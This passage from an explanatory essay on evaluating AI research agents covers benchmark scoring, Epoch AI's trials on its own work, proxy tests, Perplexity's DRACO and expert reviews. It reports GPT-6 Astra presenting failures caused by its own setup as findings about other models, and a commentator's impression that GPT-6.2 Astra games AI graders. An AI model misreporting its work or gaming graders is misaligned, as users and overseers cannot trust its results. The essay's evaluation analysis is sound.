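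It is also hard to tell from the paper's scores how often a report fails. They convert the number of failures in each group into a score:

score = 100 × cos(0.9° × failures per 100 reports)

OpenAI's o3 agent scored 44.0 for generation, which works out to 71 generation failures in 100 reports, not a 44% success rate. It also had 47 reasoning failures and 74 retrieval failures, so it averaged about two failures per report.

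The model Gemini 2.5 Flash did the classifying for the reliability check. Its labels agreed well with those of four experts on reports from two agents (0.82 and 0.85, where 0 is chance), but the check covered only the three broad groups, not the 14 types. The agents also date from 2025. Mollick (2026), a business professor who had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weak spots were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". If so, the shares may now be quite different, with less fabrication and more failures that are hard to name.

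### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. The two in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

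OpenAI's launch page for the newer of its models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result suggests that employers should try the model on their own work before relying on that claim, though it doesn't refute the claim, since industries have different standards.

An earlier trial in October shows in more detail how such a test works. As Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

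- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model received roughly the context a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against its own standards, according to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's page listing the lead researcher's reports.

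*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

In the most instructive failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, when its own setup had caused them. A deep research report can fail in the same way. Its conclusion can be wrong because the agent misread what it found, even if every figure is accurate and every citation checks out.

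Fable 5.1 failed differently on a design task. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. In general, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which developers can mostly grade automatically, and worst on work that called for judgement, which they mostly can't.

The standard is strict because "rejected or revised" covers both a useless report and a good draft that needs an hour's editing. People's drafts need editing too, and a new employee would get feedback after a first attempt. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck could easily decide which of two models with similar scores ranks higher. Only two of the five areas are close to web research, so the trial is indirect evidence about deep research agents.

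The models are improving, though. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three real tasks from his job, trying to get AI agents to do them, and the agents failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job*). By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

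### Why developers still use proxy tests

A test like BrowseComp is a proxy because it measures something developers can grade, which they hope tracks something they can't. One advantage of a proxy is that grading takes little work, so developers can test every new version of an agent. Fixed questions and saved pages also let researchers run controlled experiments, such as the comparison of search tools on BrowseComp-Plus.

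They also show progress that harder tests miss. Search skill clearly improved between April 2025 and October 2026, as the best score on BrowseComp rose from about half to 92%. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, barely moved for much of that time, so a developer who watched only that index would hardly have noticed the improvement. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*) and on under 5% in mid-2026 (HCAMag, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*).

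A low score on a proxy task is often more informative than a high one. An agent that can't find an obscure film probably can't find an obscure clinical trial either, but an agent that finds the trial may still misjudge what it means.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic impact. Test makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones rather than to compare models with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the test.

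A report can also score high without being useful because a rubric score is an average over the report's parts, while a user needs the whole report to be right. If a report has 20 essential points and an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all 20 will be right in only 36% of reports. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found a wider gap on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria of any model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

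Training on grades could widen the gap. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reactions, not from an experiment. Reward hacking would look like this to a user, but other faults could look the same.

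### When a company's own product comes first

Perplexity published DRACO, and Perplexity's agent has the highest score on it. This can happen without cheating, because a company that builds both a test and a product will base both on the same idea of good research.

Some of Perplexity's advantage may come from how it ran the comparison. It tested its own product through the system behind its website, but tested rivals through their developer interfaces, which may not match their consumer products. The OpenAI models dated from June 2025, while Perplexity's best version ran on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic offered developers no research mode, so Perplexity tested Claude as a plain model with search and code tools, and wrote the prompts itself.

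Comparing agents that use the same underlying model removes one of these differences:

| Underlying model | Perplexity's agent | Claude with search and code tools | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 20.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 10.7 points |

*DRACO* attributes the lead to how Perplexity organises the agent's work. That is plausible, but the lead nearly halved when the model improved, and better prompts for Claude might have reduced it further.

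Outsiders can check much of this. The tasks, rubrics and grading code are public, so anyone with the budget can rerun the agents, improve the prompts or change the grader. Specialists can also read a rubric and object to its criteria. Perplexity's agent stayed first when either of the other two graders was used.

Outside readers can't check how faithfully the final tasks represent what users asked for. To protect privacy, no human analyst saw the raw requests, so even Perplexity's reviewers had only the rewritten versions, apart from some published examples. Perplexity also hasn't published its check of its main grader against people.

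Zhang and colleagues included AFM, an agent from their own team, and it came ninth of 12 by RACE and eleventh on the checklists. These low rankings make deliberate favouritism unlikely, but they are little evidence of whether the checklists are any good.

Independent review would help more, but it is hard to do. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced the results of Epoch's latest reviews of AI benchmarks in general. One passed, three were flawed, and four provided too little information for a verdict. A company that wants outsiders to trust its ranking could let each rival choose its own settings, fix the grader before seeing any results, and publish every report with its marks.

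### Experts, blind readers and the clock

Asking experts whether they would accept the work comes closest to what an employer wants to know. In the Remote Labor Index, a panel of 40 judges considered whether a reasonable client would accept each project. That standard is easier to apply elsewhere than one company's house rules, but experts can still disagree about whether work meets it. Experts often disagreed about pairs of reports on DeepResearch Bench, so a single expert's verdict may partly reflect taste.

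Experts are expensive, and *DeepFact* found that they are not especially good at catching false claims. An expert's approval is probably better evidence that a report addresses the right questions than that all its figures are correct, so expert review works best alongside a fact check. Knowing which reports came from an AI may also affect experts' verdicts, especially when the AI is attempting their own jobs, as at Epoch.

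An easier check is to ask experts which of two unlabeled reports they prefer. For *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, the journalist Lee (2025) asked 19 readers for a difficult question from their own fields, then sent each of them one report from OpenAI's deep research and one from Google's, without saying which was which. Sixteen (84%) preferred OpenAI's. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 60% to 97%, so OpenAI's lead was probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

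Readers can prefer one report even when neither is good enough, so Lee also asked how the reports compared with human work. Seven of the 19 readers rated OpenAI's at or near the level of an experienced professional. OpenAI's reports also tended to be longer than Google's, and readers may favour length, as model graders can. Some readers noticed that recent events were missing, including Donald Trump's election, but readers can only notice such gaps if they already know about the events.

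These results also go out of date quickly. Two or three months later, DeepResearch Bench ranked Google's agent slightly ahead of OpenAI's. It used a different method, and Google may have improved its agent in the meantime, so it is impossible to tell whether the readers and the model grader disagreed.

Time saved is the measure closest to economic value, and the easiest to exaggerate. One of Lee's volunteers, a retired architect, received a 15,000-word building code checklist that took the agent 28 minutes. The architect estimated that a person would need six to eight hours or more to prepare something similar. Most of the other volunteers gave even higher estimates for their own reports. But this is the time a person would need to produce the report, and the person who uses the agent still has to check it:

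time saved = time by hand − (time to write the request + time to check the report + time to fix it)

Reading 15,000 words takes about an hour. The official code was partly behind a paywall, so the agent drew on documents from Arkansas, Nevada, California and Washington, and an architect would have to find out which rules apply to the building. Suppose the job takes seven hours by hand, and reading, checking and fixing the report takes five, saving two hours. If one report in five is so poor that the architect gives up on it after two hours and starts again by hand, the average saving falls to 1.2 hours.

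Measuring the time saved properly means randomly assigning jobs to people with or without the agent. A trial with 50 jobs in each group would take about 640 hours of professional work. If job times typically varied by three hours either side of the average, the result would have a margin of error of about 1.2 hours, which is as large as the saving. Someone would also need to check the finished work, because an architect who accepts a wrong checklist without reading it will appear to have saved the most time.
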